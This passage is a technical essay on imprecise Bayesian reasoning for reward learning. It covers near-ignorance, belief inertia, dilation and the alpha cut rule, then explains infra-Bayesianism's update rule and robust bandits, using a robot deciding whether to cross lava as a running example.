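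In an earlier paper, *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2007) explain that this model can learn because it doesn't assume complete ignorance about $\theta$. With $s = 1$, for example, the robot starts out certain that the first two designers have at most a 25% chance of disagreeing about lava. If it knew only that the order in which it meets designers doesn't matter, that chance could be as high as 50%. A small $s$ therefore amounts to assuming that designers are alike, which is why the robot can learn so much about the next designer from just a few.

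### When the robot can't observe the answer directly

The example assumes that the robot can see whether each designer minds lava. Piatti and colleagues studied what happens when an agent sees only a signal of what it wants to know, such as a medical test result instead of the disease.

In their setting, each case has a hidden category, and $\theta$ now stands for the unknown chances of all the categories. The agent knows the probability of each signal given the category, and the signal depends on $\theta$ only through the category. Let $d$ be the signals observed so far, and let $f$ be a bounded, continuous function of $\theta$ with maximum $f_{\max}$. Their theorem has three conditions:

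1. Before the data, the set of priors gives $f$ an upper expectation of $f_{\max}$.
2. The likelihood $P(d \mid \theta)$ is greater than zero at every point where $f$ reaches its maximum.
3. The likelihood is continuous near those points.

If all three hold, then $\overline{E}(f \mid d) = f_{\max}$, so the data leave the upper expectation unchanged. Likewise, the lower expectation stays at the minimum of $f$. So if the likelihood is positive and continuous for every $\theta$, the agent remains completely ignorant about any quantity it was completely ignorant about before seeing the data.

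Suppose a doctor wants to know what share of a population has a disease, and the test sometimes gives false positives and false negatives. Any list of results could then occur whatever the share is, so a near-ignorant doctor learns nothing about the share from any number of tests, even if the error rate is one in a billion.

The reason is that the set contains priors that put almost all their probability near an extreme value. If the robot sees directly that one designer doesn't mind lava, it knows that $\theta = 1$ is impossible, and this lowers its estimate of $\theta$ under every prior concentrated near 1. Suppose instead that it hears only reports, which are wrong 1% of the time. If all designers minded lava, the probability of 50 reports that they don't would be $10^{-100}$. This isn't zero, and the set includes priors so concentrated near $\theta = 1$ that even 50 such reports barely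 change them.

An agent with a single prior can still learn when reports are sometimes wrong. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the probability that the next designer minds lava is about 0.019 after 50 reports, whether the reports are perfect or wrong 1% of the time. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and $s = 1$, that probability is at most 0.02 if the reports are perfect, but can be anywhere from 0 to 1 if they are sometimes wrong.

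### Does the theorem apply to human feedback?

Piatti and colleagues do not apply their theorem to reward learning, so its assumptions need checking one at a time.

The hidden category is whether a designer minds lava, and the robot sees only what she says or chooses. The theorem also requires a known probability for each answer. Models of noisily optimal people, like the one in inverse reward design, supply these probabilities. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a designer chooses between crossing and the detour. If she minds lava, she picks crossing by mistake about once in 15,000 times, and if she doesn't mind, she picks it about 60% of the time.

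In practice nobody knows $\beta$ exactly, but this doesn't help the robot. If it averages over several values of $\beta$, every answer still has a positive probability. The answers must also depend on each designer's own preference and not on how common that preference is, which seems reasonable unless designers copy one another.

The likelihood is positive because a noisily optimal person has some chance of giving any answer. It is continuous because it is the product of the answers' probabilities, each of which is a weighted average that changes smoothly with $\theta$. The remaining condition concerns the robot's own beliefs, and the imprecise Dirichlet model satisfies it by design.

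A robot that combines the imprecise Dirichlet model with the usual model of human error therefore meets all the conditions. It could question a million designers, and its probabilities that the next one minds lava would still span the whole range from 0 to 1. If it works for only one designer, the calculation with two reward functions gives the same result.

This happens even though the feedback is very informative. One choice of crossing favours "harmless" by nearly 9,000 to one. If the robot's set ended at 0.999, its highest probability would fall to about 0.10 after one such choice and to about 0.00001 after two. The near-ignorant robot fails to learn because it does not exclude a few extreme priors.

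The robot could learn by treating some answers as impossible. For the imprecise Dirichlet model, Piatti and colleagues prove that the upper probability of a category falls below 1 exactly when the agent sees a signal that this category could never produce. Suppose the robot assumes that a designer who minds lava never approves a crossing, while one who doesn't mind might still forbid it. An approval then lowers the highest probability that the next designer minds, which is the only probability a maxmin robot uses. Methods that keep a feasible set make a similar assumption when they discard every reward function that conflicts with the feedback. This assumption is risky because a designer who minds lava might approve a crossing by mistake.

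Piatti and colleagues conclude that near-ignorance is doubtful in real applications and suggest looking for weak beliefs that are somewhat stronger than near-ignorance. The robot would then have to rule out some extreme priors before it has any evidence against them.

### Belief inertia

Philosophers call the failure to learn "belief inertia". Many discuss it through the work of James Joyce, who argues that a credal set should contain every probability function compatible with the evidence. If you know nothing about a coin, your set then gives heads every probability from 0 to 1, and it still does after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Joyce accepts this because, in his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no definite opinion about how the tosses should change their mind.

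Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is too widespread to accept. He first considers leaving out priors whose means are close to 0 or 1, a remedy that Joyce mentions but doesn't endorse. Vallinder proves that this fails if the priors can be arbitrarily strong, because for any data and any value inside the starting interval, updating some permitted prior on the data gives that value.

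In the lava example, suppose the robot allows prior means from 0.01 to 0.10 and any strength. It meets 1,000 designers, and none of them minds lava. If a prior has a mean of 0.095 and the strength of 18,000 earlier designers, its mean falls only to 0.09, so a maxmin robot still takes the detour. That prior would eventually reach the right answer if the robot kept meeting designers, but the set would always contain a stronger prior that had not yet reached it.

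Vallinder then asks which probability functions are compatible with no evidence at all. Some plausible principles restrict them, such as the rule that an agent should match its belief to a known chance. But these principles apply once the agent has learned something, and they leave its starting beliefs open. An agent that follows Joyce's view therefore begins with a vacuous belief about every proposition that logic doesn't settle. It could escape this ignorance by learning the chances directly, but in practice it would have to rely on a physical theory or an expert, and it is just as ignorant about whether to trust those. Vallinder concludes that the agent stays completely ignorant about almost everything its evidence doesn't logically prove or disprove.

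He says this is an objection to Joyce's demand to include every compatible prior, not to credal sets in general. An agent can avoid the problem by starting with a smaller set, but it then goes beyond its evidence, which was Joyce's complaint about single priors. A programmer who only wants a robot that works need not share Joyce's principle and can choose a smaller set, though the evidence alone doesn't justify that choice.

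Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends credal sets by separating two kinds of ignorance. The vacuous set includes bizarre priors, such as one that becomes nearly certain of tails after seeing heads. Bradley thinks an agent that can't rule these out has no basis for learning, so inertia is the correct result. An agent that knows it is watching repeated tosses of one coin can learn, even if it keeps priors with means close to 0 and 1, provided that it limits their strength. It then gets the same interval as in the imprecise Dirichlet model, which converges on the true chance of heads.

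Bradley thinks the limit on strength can reflect how much risk an agent is willing to take in drawing conclusions. This seems a fair description, and it means that two reasonable programmers could choose different limits.

The philosopher Sarah Moss responds to inertia by restricting the set of priors as a whole. According to Bradley, she holds that rational agents should not have maximally imprecise beliefs that leave them unable to learn, and that checking each prior separately can't enforce this. Bradley replies that some sets of priors still allow learning when the starting interval is 0 to 1, and that his limit on strength applies to each prior separately.

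He is right about coins the agent can see. But his limited set is still near-ignorant, so the theorem of Piatti and colleagues applies to it whenever observations could be wrong. Whether an agent can learn therefore depends on the kind of evidence it gets as well as on which priors the set contains. This gives some support to Moss's idea of judging the set as a whole.

### Dropping priors that predicted badly

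Another response changes how the agent updates. The alpha cut rule drops any prior that gave the evidence a probability below a fraction $\alpha$ of the highest that any prior in the set gave it. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. Vallinder considers a simpler rule with a fixed threshold, and points out that it can empty the set and can make the result depend on the order of the evidence. The alpha cut can't empty the set, because it always keeps the prior that gave the evidence the highest probability.

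Suppose the robot has a vacuous belief about its designer and sets $\alpha = 0.75$. After one of the three-to-one observations, the rule drops every prior above 0.375, and Bayes' rule lowers the rest to at most 0.17. If the robot reapplies the rule to all its evidence each time, its highest probability is about 0.042 after two observations and 0.013 after three, so it crosses after three. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs five. The rule works with noisy evidence because it doesn't need anything to be impossible. But if the evidence is equally probable under both reward functions, all the priors predict it equally well, so the rule drops none. Training without lava therefore still leaves the robot completely ignorant about lava.

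In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in a betting game from the group's earlier paper, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024). An agent watches four tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and can then bet on the fifth. A ticket for heads has a random price between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if the coin lands heads. A ticket for tails costs 1 minus that price. Each test has 1,000 rounds with the same coin, and the agent remembers every toss.

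The standard Bayesian agent, called Stan, starts with a uniform prior on the coin's bias. The imprecise agents start with a set of priors whose probabilities of heads range over every value from 0.01 to 0.99. They choose by Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 1/4 on the worst case, because this did better than other rules for credal sets in earlier studies. One of them updates every prior, and another uses the alpha cut with $\alpha = 0.75$.

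Each coin's chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Both imprecise agents did about as well as Stan with the more balanced coins but earned less with the most biased ones. Peden and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two imprecise agents, so the alpha cut didn't remove this disadvantage. Radzvilas and colleagues had also tried Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines evidence by a different rule, and it didn't remove the disadvantage either.

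One example shows how the imprecise agents lose money. Suppose eight of the first nine tosses are heads, and a ticket for heads costs 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 0.82, so it bets on heads. The agent that updates every prior has an interval for heads from 0.08 to 0.98. It values the bet on heads at 0.06 and the bet on tails at 0.39, so it bets on tails. The alpha cut narrows the interval to between 0.74 and 0.98, but it also raises the lowest probability of tails, and the agent still bets on tails.

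Peden and colleagues regard this as a dilemma, because an agent whose set is wide enough to represent ignorance learns too slowly to bet well. But the priors at the ends of their set each have the strength of 100 tosses, while Stan's has the strength of two. An imprecise Dirichlet model with $s = 2$ would start with a wider interval, from 0 to 1, and after the same nine tosses the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.91. That agent would bet on heads, as Stan does. One bet is little evidence about performance over 1,000 rounds, but it suggests that much of the slowness comes from the strength of the priors and not from the width of the set.

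The tests also say little about caution, since the score is average profit and no bet in this game can lose more than 1.

The alpha cut has other problems. After one toss lands heads, the interval for the probability of heads goes from [0.01, 0.99] to [0.74, 0.99], so the agent has already decided that the coin isn't fair. If the agent starts with a vacuous set and the coin always lands heads, its interval becomes [0.75, 1] after the first toss and is still the same after 200, when Stan's probability of heads is 0.995.

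This second problem seems to come from how Peden and colleagues apply the rule. They set the lowest probability of heads on the next toss at 0.75 times the highest. If the agent instead compared how well each prior predicted the whole run of 200 heads, it would drop a prior that fixed the chance of heads at 0.99, because that prior gave the run a probability of only 0.13. The rule may therefore be able to learn faster from a long run than their version suggests.

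Their version can also lead to a guaranteed loss. After three heads and one tail, the lowest probability is 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails, which add up to more than 1. If tickets for heads and tails cost 0.6 each and the agent considers them separately, it buys both, paying 1.2 to win exactly 1.

Peden and colleagues prefer a method called calibration, which uses the confidence intervals of classical statistics as the agent's probabilities. In earlier tests, a calibrated agent started with an interval from 0 to 1 and did as well as Stan. After 292 heads in a row, its interval is 0.995 to 1. However, calibration lacks dynamic consistency, and the agent's success in the game depended on 50% confidence intervals, which are much narrower than the 95% intervals usual in science. For something the agent has never observed, such as a first designer's view of lava, the interval is still 0 to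 1.

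## What is infra-Bayesianism, and how does it update a set of beliefs?

Some sets of priors never narrow, however much evidence arrives. Others widen as soon as the agent learns something, whatever it learns, and the agent may then abandon a good plan. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making with an update rule that prevents the agent from abandoning its plan in this way. The rule keeps track of what the agent would have earned if the evidence had come out differently.

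### When every answer makes the agent less certain

Suppose two coins are tossed out of an agent's sight. Coin X is fair, coin Y has an unknown bias, and neither toss affects the other. The agent can accept a bet that pays 1 if X landed heads, or refuse it and receive 0.4. Before the agent chooses, it is truthfully told whether the two coins landed the same way.

Let $\beta$ be the probability that Y lands heads. The agent's credal set includes every $\beta$ from 0 to 1. X has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads under every member, so before the announcement the bet has a lower expectation of 0.5, and a maxmin agent intends to accept. The coins match with probability $\tfrac12\beta + \tfrac12(1-\beta) = \tfrac12$, whatever $\beta$ is. Bayes' rule then gives

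$$P(\text{X heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\beta/2}{1/2} = \beta, \qquad P(\text{X heads} \mid \text{no match}) = 1-\beta.$$

After either answer, the probability that X landed heads can be anything from 0 to 1. The lower expectation of the bet drops from 0.5 to 0, so the agent refuses it and takes the 0.4.

This widening is called dilation. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler define it as occurring when the agent's original interval for an event lies strictly inside the new interval, whatever the result of an experiment. They build on 1993 work by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who proved that dilation requires the members of the set to disagree about whether the evidence makes the event more or less likely. In the example, a match is evidence for heads if $\beta$ is above 1/2 and for tails if it is below. Dilation can't occur if the event and the evidence are independent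 under every member.

It can happen to the robot at the lava too. Suppose a survey of designers has fixed $p$ at 0.03, so the robot plans to cross, for an expected reward of -3. Beside the lava is a lamp, which may be red or green. Designers who don't mind lava set it to red half the time. Designers who do mind set it to red with some probability $r$, and the robot has no idea what $r$ is. If the lamp is red, the probability that this designer minds becomes

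$$\frac{0.03\,r}{0.03\,r + 0.485},$$

which ranges from 0 to about 0.058. If the lamp is green, the range is the same. Either way, the upper end is now above the threshold of 0.04, and the robot takes the detour. A lamp with an unknown meaning has made it give up an expected reward of -3 for one of -4.

The lava crossing doesn't have this problem when the only uncertainty is about $p$. With $p$ from 0.01 to 0.10, every plan does at least as badly at 0.10 as at any other value, both before and after any evidence whose meaning the robot knows. The robot therefore behaves like one with a single prior of 0.10, and its plans stay consistent. The problem arises when different plans have different worst cases in the set.

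### Paying to avoid free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it acts. For example, an agent sure that $\beta = 0.3$ refuses the bet after a match, because heads then has a probability of 0.3, and accepts it otherwise, because heads then has a probability of 0.7. It earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.5 without the announcement. An agent sure of any other value of $\beta$ also expects to do at least as well with the announcement as without it.

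A maxmin agent that updates each member separately has the opposite attitude. If it can foresee its own behaviour, it knows it will earn 0.5 in expectation if it chooses before the announcement and 0.4 if it waits. It would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid hearing the announcement, although an agent using any single prior from the set would give up nothing.

The agent's four possible plans show where this loss comes from.

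| Plan | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Accept whatever the answer | 0.5 |
| Accept only after a match | 0.2 |
| Accept only if they differ | 0.2 |
| Refuse whatever the answer | 0.4 |

The best plan is to accept regardless of the answer. An agent that chooses only after hearing the answer is dynamically inconsistent, because it follows the last plan in the table, which it ranked lower at the start.

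Adam Elga raises a related problem with a pair of bets that a maxmin agent refuses if it considers them one at a time. Pedersen and Wheeler, citing Seidenfeld, object that Elga treats choosing step by step as equivalent to choosing a whole plan at the start. The two are equivalent for an agent with a single prior, but not for one with a set of priors. This objection answers the claim that credal sets are incoherent, but leaves open what the agent should do when the two ways of choosing lead to different decisions.

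### Is dilation a mistake?

The philosopher Roger White regards examples like the two coins as a decisive objection to credal sets. He argues that if you know nothing about Y, hearing that X matches it shouldn't change your view of a coin you know to be fair. James Joyce replies that the announcement is highly relevant to X even if you know nothing about Y. He thinks your probability for X should spread out over a range, because you have received evidence but don't know whether it counts for or against X.

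Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They distinguish two events being independent under every member of a set from one event being "epistemically irrelevant" to another, which means that learning the first leaves the lower and upper probabilities of the second unchanged. These conditions are the same with a single prior but can differ with a set. If an agent knows that an announcement is irrelevant, its set should reflect this, and they call dilation "improper" when the set does not. They argue that White and Joyce actually disagree about which set fits the story.

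That diagnosis seems reasonable in general, but it doesn't help an agent much here. If the tosses are independent, the probability of heads after a match is exactly $\beta$. The agent could keep it at 1/2 only if it knew that Y was fair, which it doesn't. So Joyce seems right about the belief, but his reply doesn't make it sensible to refuse the bet.

Another response is to update selectively. Under Henry Kyburg's theory, the agent uses the most precise estimate available, so it would keep 1/2 and ignore the announcement. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed that the agent first work out whether a piece of evidence is worth updating on.

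Economists have a different remedy. They require the set of priors to be rectangular, a condition Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider published in 2003. A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's probabilities for the possible announcements, a second member's beliefs after a match and a third member's beliefs after a mismatch. With a rectangular set, updating each member separately is dynamically consistent under maxmin.

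The set in the coin example isn't rectangular, because the probability of heads is $\beta$ after a match and $1-\beta$ after a mismatch, with the same $\beta$ in both. To make the set rectangular, we would have to add the combination in which heads has probability 0 after either answer. Under that combination, the overall probability of heads is also 0, so the agent would refuse the bet from the start. It would now be consistent, but only because it no longer treated X as a fair coin. Likewise, the robot at the lava would have to replace its surveyed value of 0.03 with the whole range from 0 to 0.058, and it would plan a detour before seeing the lamp.

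Rectangularity also depends on what evidence the agent expects. If a programmer builds a rectangular set for one lamp, the set may not stay rectangular when the robot finds a second. This makes the remedy awkward for situations nobody foresaw.

### A world too large to be a hypothesis

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for a different reason. Appel writes under the name Diffractor, and Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), start from the problem of realizability. Bayesian learning works well when one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. But the real world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents at least as complicated, so no hypothesis the agent can compute will describe all of it. (They now call their original notation obsolete and recommend *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series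 by Brittany Gelb.)

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy says that a Bayesian agent in effect holds a dogmatic belief that the world is simple. It can only work with hypotheses simple enough to compute, so it assigns probability 1 to the claim that one of them is true. If none is true, the theorem that its predictions will converge to what really happens no longer applies. Adding a perfect model of itself doesn't solve the problem, because the model would have to predict the agent's own choice, and the agent could read the prediction and do the opposite.

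Kosoy and Appel's solution lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0. It has no idea about the odd-numbered bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for any program to compute. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. Some make the odd-numbered bits random, some make them all 1, and some give them patterns the agent could never work out. Averaging these distributions into one would commit the agent to definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits, which might be badly wrong.

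An agent can hold many such hypotheses and give each an ordinary prior probability. It scores a policy by finding the lowest expected return within each hypothesis and averaging these values, weighted by the prior. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing the next even bit. It assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that even bits are 0, and 0.2 to a hypothesis that allows any value for every bit. Guessing 0 scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, while guessing 1 scores 0. The agent can therefore use the pattern in the even bits without modelling the rest of the environment.

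The worst case is now taken only over what each hypothesis leaves open. But someone still has to choose the prior over hypotheses and decide what each one leaves open.

### Scales and added constants

A set of probability distributions is enough for an agent to choose a policy at the start. Kosoy notes in the AXRP interview that the agent could choose its whole policy in advance and follow it without ever updating. If the agent does update, it needs to store more information than the set to keep following that policy.

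Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda \geq 0$ is a scale and $b \geq 0$ is an added constant. A history is a full sequence of actions and observations. If $f$ gives the return of each history, the member's value for $f$ is

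$$a(f) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

An infradistribution $\Psi$ is a set of such pairs, and its lower expectation is the value given by its worst member:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \inf_{a\in\Psi} a(f).$$

A credal set is the special case where every scale is 1 and every constant is 0. In the full theory, an infradistribution must also meet some technical conditions, such as being closed and convex.

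There are two ways to combine infradistributions. An ordinary mixture takes every possible selection of one member from each and averages the selected members using fixed weights. A Knightian mixture puts all the members into one set without weights. Suppose $p = 0.01$ under one hypothesis and $p = 0.10$ under another. An ordinary mixture with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives $p = 0.0325$, so the robot crosses the lava for an expected reward of -3.25. A Knightian mixture gives crossing a score of -10, so the robot takes the detour. The agent can use both kinds at once, for instance by averaging over risks it has statistics on and taking the worst case over the rest. But the theory doesn't determine which kind of mixture to use for each uncertainty, and the robot's route in the lava example depends on that choice.

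### The update rule

Suppose the agent makes an observation. Let $L$ equal 1 for histories that fit it and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the return function. The first step of the update changes each member as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The term $\mu L$ is the part of the distribution that fits the observation, without rescaling to sum to one. The term $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the expected return from the histories that the observation rules out, and the update adds it to the constant.

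In the coin example, suppose the agent plans to accept whatever the answer is, and then hears that the coins match. A mismatch with X landing heads had probability $(1-\beta)/2$ and would have earned 1, so the constant becomes $(1-\beta)/2$. Accepting now earns $\beta/2$ from the remaining histories, and refusing earns $0.4 \times 1/2 = 0.2$.

| $\beta$ | Added constant | Total for accepting | Total for refusing |
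|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0 = 0.20 |

The worst total is 0.5 for accepting and 0.2 for refusing, so the agent accepts, as it had planned. In the earlier table, the plans "accept whatever the answer" and "accept only if they differ" had the same values before the announcement. When the agent updated each member separately, a low $\beta$ made accepting look very bad after a match. The constant corrects for this, because the members that make accepting look bad after a match also make it look good after a mismatch.

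The same calculation keeps the robot on its planned route when it sees a red lamp. Crossing scores -3 for every $r$, while the detour scores as little as -4.94. (The constants must not be negative, so strictly we should first add 100 to every return, but this raises both scores equally.)

The second step rescales the set so that a return of 0 in every remaining history scores 0 and a return of 1 scores 1. In the coin example, the two scores double to 1 and 0.4. Their order is unchanged, but they are no longer forecasts, since accepting the bet scores 1 even though the agent isn't certain to win.

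Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which updating each environment separately produces a tie. The agent sees a fair coin land and then calls "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for a correct call and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it calls, while after heads it earns 1 for calling "tails" and 0 for calling "heads". If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates this way could earn 0 with either call. Before the flip, the best plan was to call "tails" every time, which guarantees at least 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for calling what the coin shows. Under that plan, the ruled-out tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these constants breaks the tie, because the worst case is again 0.5 for calling "tails" and 0.25 for calling "heads".

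The scale matters when members gave the evidence different probabilities. Suppose member A gave it 0.5 and member B gave it 0.01, and the agent's plan would have earned 0.6 under both if the evidence had been different. The constants are 0.3 for A and 0.594 for B. The first option now earns 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the second earns 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B. If the agent updated each member separately, it would compare worst cases of 0.1 and 0.2 and pick the second option. With the scales and constants, the worst cases are 0.595 for the first option and 0.4 for the second, so it picks the first. Because B gave the evidence such a low probability, the rewards under B now have little effect on the choice.

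Under maxmin, this update doesn't cure belief inertia. The robot in the earlier example had a set of priors containing every probability from 0 to 1 that its designer minds lava, and it then saw 20 signs that she didn't. Before it saw any signs, the plan "cross after 20 such signs" had a worst-case score slightly below -4, because a designer who minds might still produce them by chance. Always taking the detour scored exactly -4. The infra-Bayesian robot therefore takes the detour for ever, even after the 20 signs, because its update keeps it to the plan it would have chosen at the start.

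### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose the set has only one member, with a scale of 1 and a constant of 0. After the first step, the value of any return function $f$ is $\mu(Lf) + \mu((1-L)g)$. The second term is the same for every option that is still open, so subtracting it in the rescaling step removes it. The rescaling then divides by $\mu(L)$, the probability of the observation, which leaves

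$$\frac{\mu(Lf)}{\mu(L)} = \mathbb{E}_\mu[f \mid L].$$

An agent with a single prior can update by Bayes' rule and safely forget the branch that an observation rules out, because that branch no longer affects its choices. If the agent has a set of priors, the ruled-out branch adds a different constant to the expected utility under each prior, and these constants affect which prior gives the lowest total.

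Aryal and colleagues also point out that the first step is linear (it turns straight lines into straight lines), so a program needs to store and update only the corners of the set. In simulations where the set had a single member, their agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one.

### Environments that depend on the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers the agent two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. Taking both always gains an extra $1,000, but agents that take both usually find the opaque box empty.

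Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, but in Newcomb's problem it responds to the agent's policy. Infra-Bayesianism can handle this because the worst case is chosen after the policy is fixed. Kosoy and Appel include one environment for each prediction the predictor might make, and add an imaginary rule, which they call the "Nirvana trick", that an agent receives infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong. An environment with a wrong prediction is then never the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives a less artificial version with the same result, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. The worst-case value over an empty set is infinite by convention.

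Aryal and colleagues let the infradistribution depend directly on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and a full opaque box holds 10. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, always taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and always taking both earns $10(1-\alpha)+1$. One box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and their agent switches at that threshold. The agent is told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this tests how it chooses, not whether it can learn.

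The Nirvana trick fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the first behind after seeing the second full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty, so the agent never sees that box full and can't show that the prediction was wrong. Kosoy describes two fixes, one using infinitely small probabilities and one adding random noise to the agent's actions, and calls both a little hacky.

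In the "counterfactual mugging" thought experiment, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent stays consistent with that policy and pays even after it has seen heads and has nothing left to gain. Someone who thinks that ruled-out possibilities shouldn't affect present choices will see this as a fault, and could object to the added constants in the coin example for the same reason.

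### What if the reward is unknown?

The update formula contains the return function $g$. Bayes' rule has no such term, so a Bayesian agent can update its beliefs before deciding what it wants. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says that the infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's utility function and on what the agent would have done if the evidence had been different. In the coin example, an agent that had planned to refuse after a mismatch would have a constant of 0.2 for every $\beta$. After a match, accepting would then score 0.2 and refusing 0.4, so it would refuse.

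Two robots that start with the same set and see the same evidence can therefore end up with different infradistributions if they have different rewards. This is a problem for a robot that is still inferring its reward, because the constant depends on the value of the ruled-out branch, which the robot can't calculate without knowing its reward function.

One solution is to treat the designer's preferences as part of the world. The robot would use a single return function that depends on both what happens and whether the designer minds lava, as in the lamp example. However, the robot may never observe the designer's preferences, so the histories in the formula would have to include facts it can't see.

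A single return function also needs a common zero point for the candidate rewards. In the original crossing, adding 100 to every outcome for a designer who minds lava changed the maxmin robot's route, and it would change the infra-Bayesian robot's route in the same way when $p$ ranges from 0.01 to 0.10. In the lamp example, $p$ is fixed at 0.03, so the same addition raises every plan's score by 3 and the infra-Bayesian robot still crosses. But it would make a robot that updates each member separately switch from the detour to crossing. The infra-Bayesian update therefore adds no dependence on the zero point, though it preserves any that was already in the plan.

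### Objections and replies

According to Kosoy, the agent reasons from the worst case because this provides a guarantee. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which, it will eventually get at least the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning provides nothing comparable. Kosoy was replying to a reader in an online discussion who saw no need for the agent to assume the worst and suggested that best-case reasoning might give the same results. It can in Newcomb's problem, if a wrong prediction leads to an infinitely bad outcome.

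The reader also doubted that caution could justify the rule, since people's aversion to risk looks different from always assuming the worst. Kosoy replied that infradistributions can represent a wide range of attitudes to risk. The reader then worried that an infradistribution mixes up how the world is with how much risk the agent will accept. If the odd bits in a sequence come from another agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1, a cautious person might place a small bet on 1, while an agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet on them. The worry seems justified, since two programmers with the same evidence could choose different infradistributions because one is more cautious.

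Another objection was that if a meteor might strike at any moment, an agent that plans for the worst could spend its time saying goodbye. Appel and Kosoy's side conceded this for a Knightian mixture of "meteor" and "no meteor", but not for an ordinary one. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.95 to $p = 0.01$ and 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, so either route could end at -100. Crossing scores $0.95 \times (-1) + 0.05 \times (-100) = -5.95$ and the detour scores -8.8. The possible disaster contributes -5 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice. In a Knightian mixture, both routes would score -100 and the robot would have no reason to prefer either. The reply works only if somebody supplies the 0.05, or at least agrees that the meteor should be given a probability.

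Some readers asked about other rules, such as Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret. Kosoy replied that minimax regret reduces to maxmin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. In the lava crossing example, suppose the member under which the designer minds lava has an added constant of 4, which cancels the -4 of her best route, and the other member has a constant of 0. Crossing then has a worst score of -96 and the detour has a worst score of -4, which are the negatives of the two routes' largest regrets. An infradistribution can therefore record a zero point for each candidate reward, but the programmer still has to choose it.

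Kosoy credits the update rule to a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler, who expressed it in terms of preferences between actions. She says the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning. She has also questioned whether the theory needed a neat update rule, since good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

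## What has infra-Bayesianism proved, and does it cover unknown rewards?

Since 2024, Kosoy and two co-authors have proved that an agent can learn to do well even if its hypotheses describe only part of the world. Their theorems are about a repeated game called a robust bandit, which needs only ordinary credal sets, without the scales and added constants of infradistributions. In all of these theorems, the agent knows its reward function from the start.

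### The robust bandit game

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options called "arms". In the simplest version, each arm's rewards follow a fixed but unknown distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a credal set, and an adversary chooses a distribution from that set in every round.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the game as follows. The learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. Before play starts, the adversary picks one of them, $h^*$, as the true hypothesis and doesn't reveal it. Each of the $T$ rounds then has four steps:

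1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set $h^*(x_t)$.
3. Chance draws an outcome $y_t$ from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward $r(x_t, y_t)$, where $r$ is a function it already knows.

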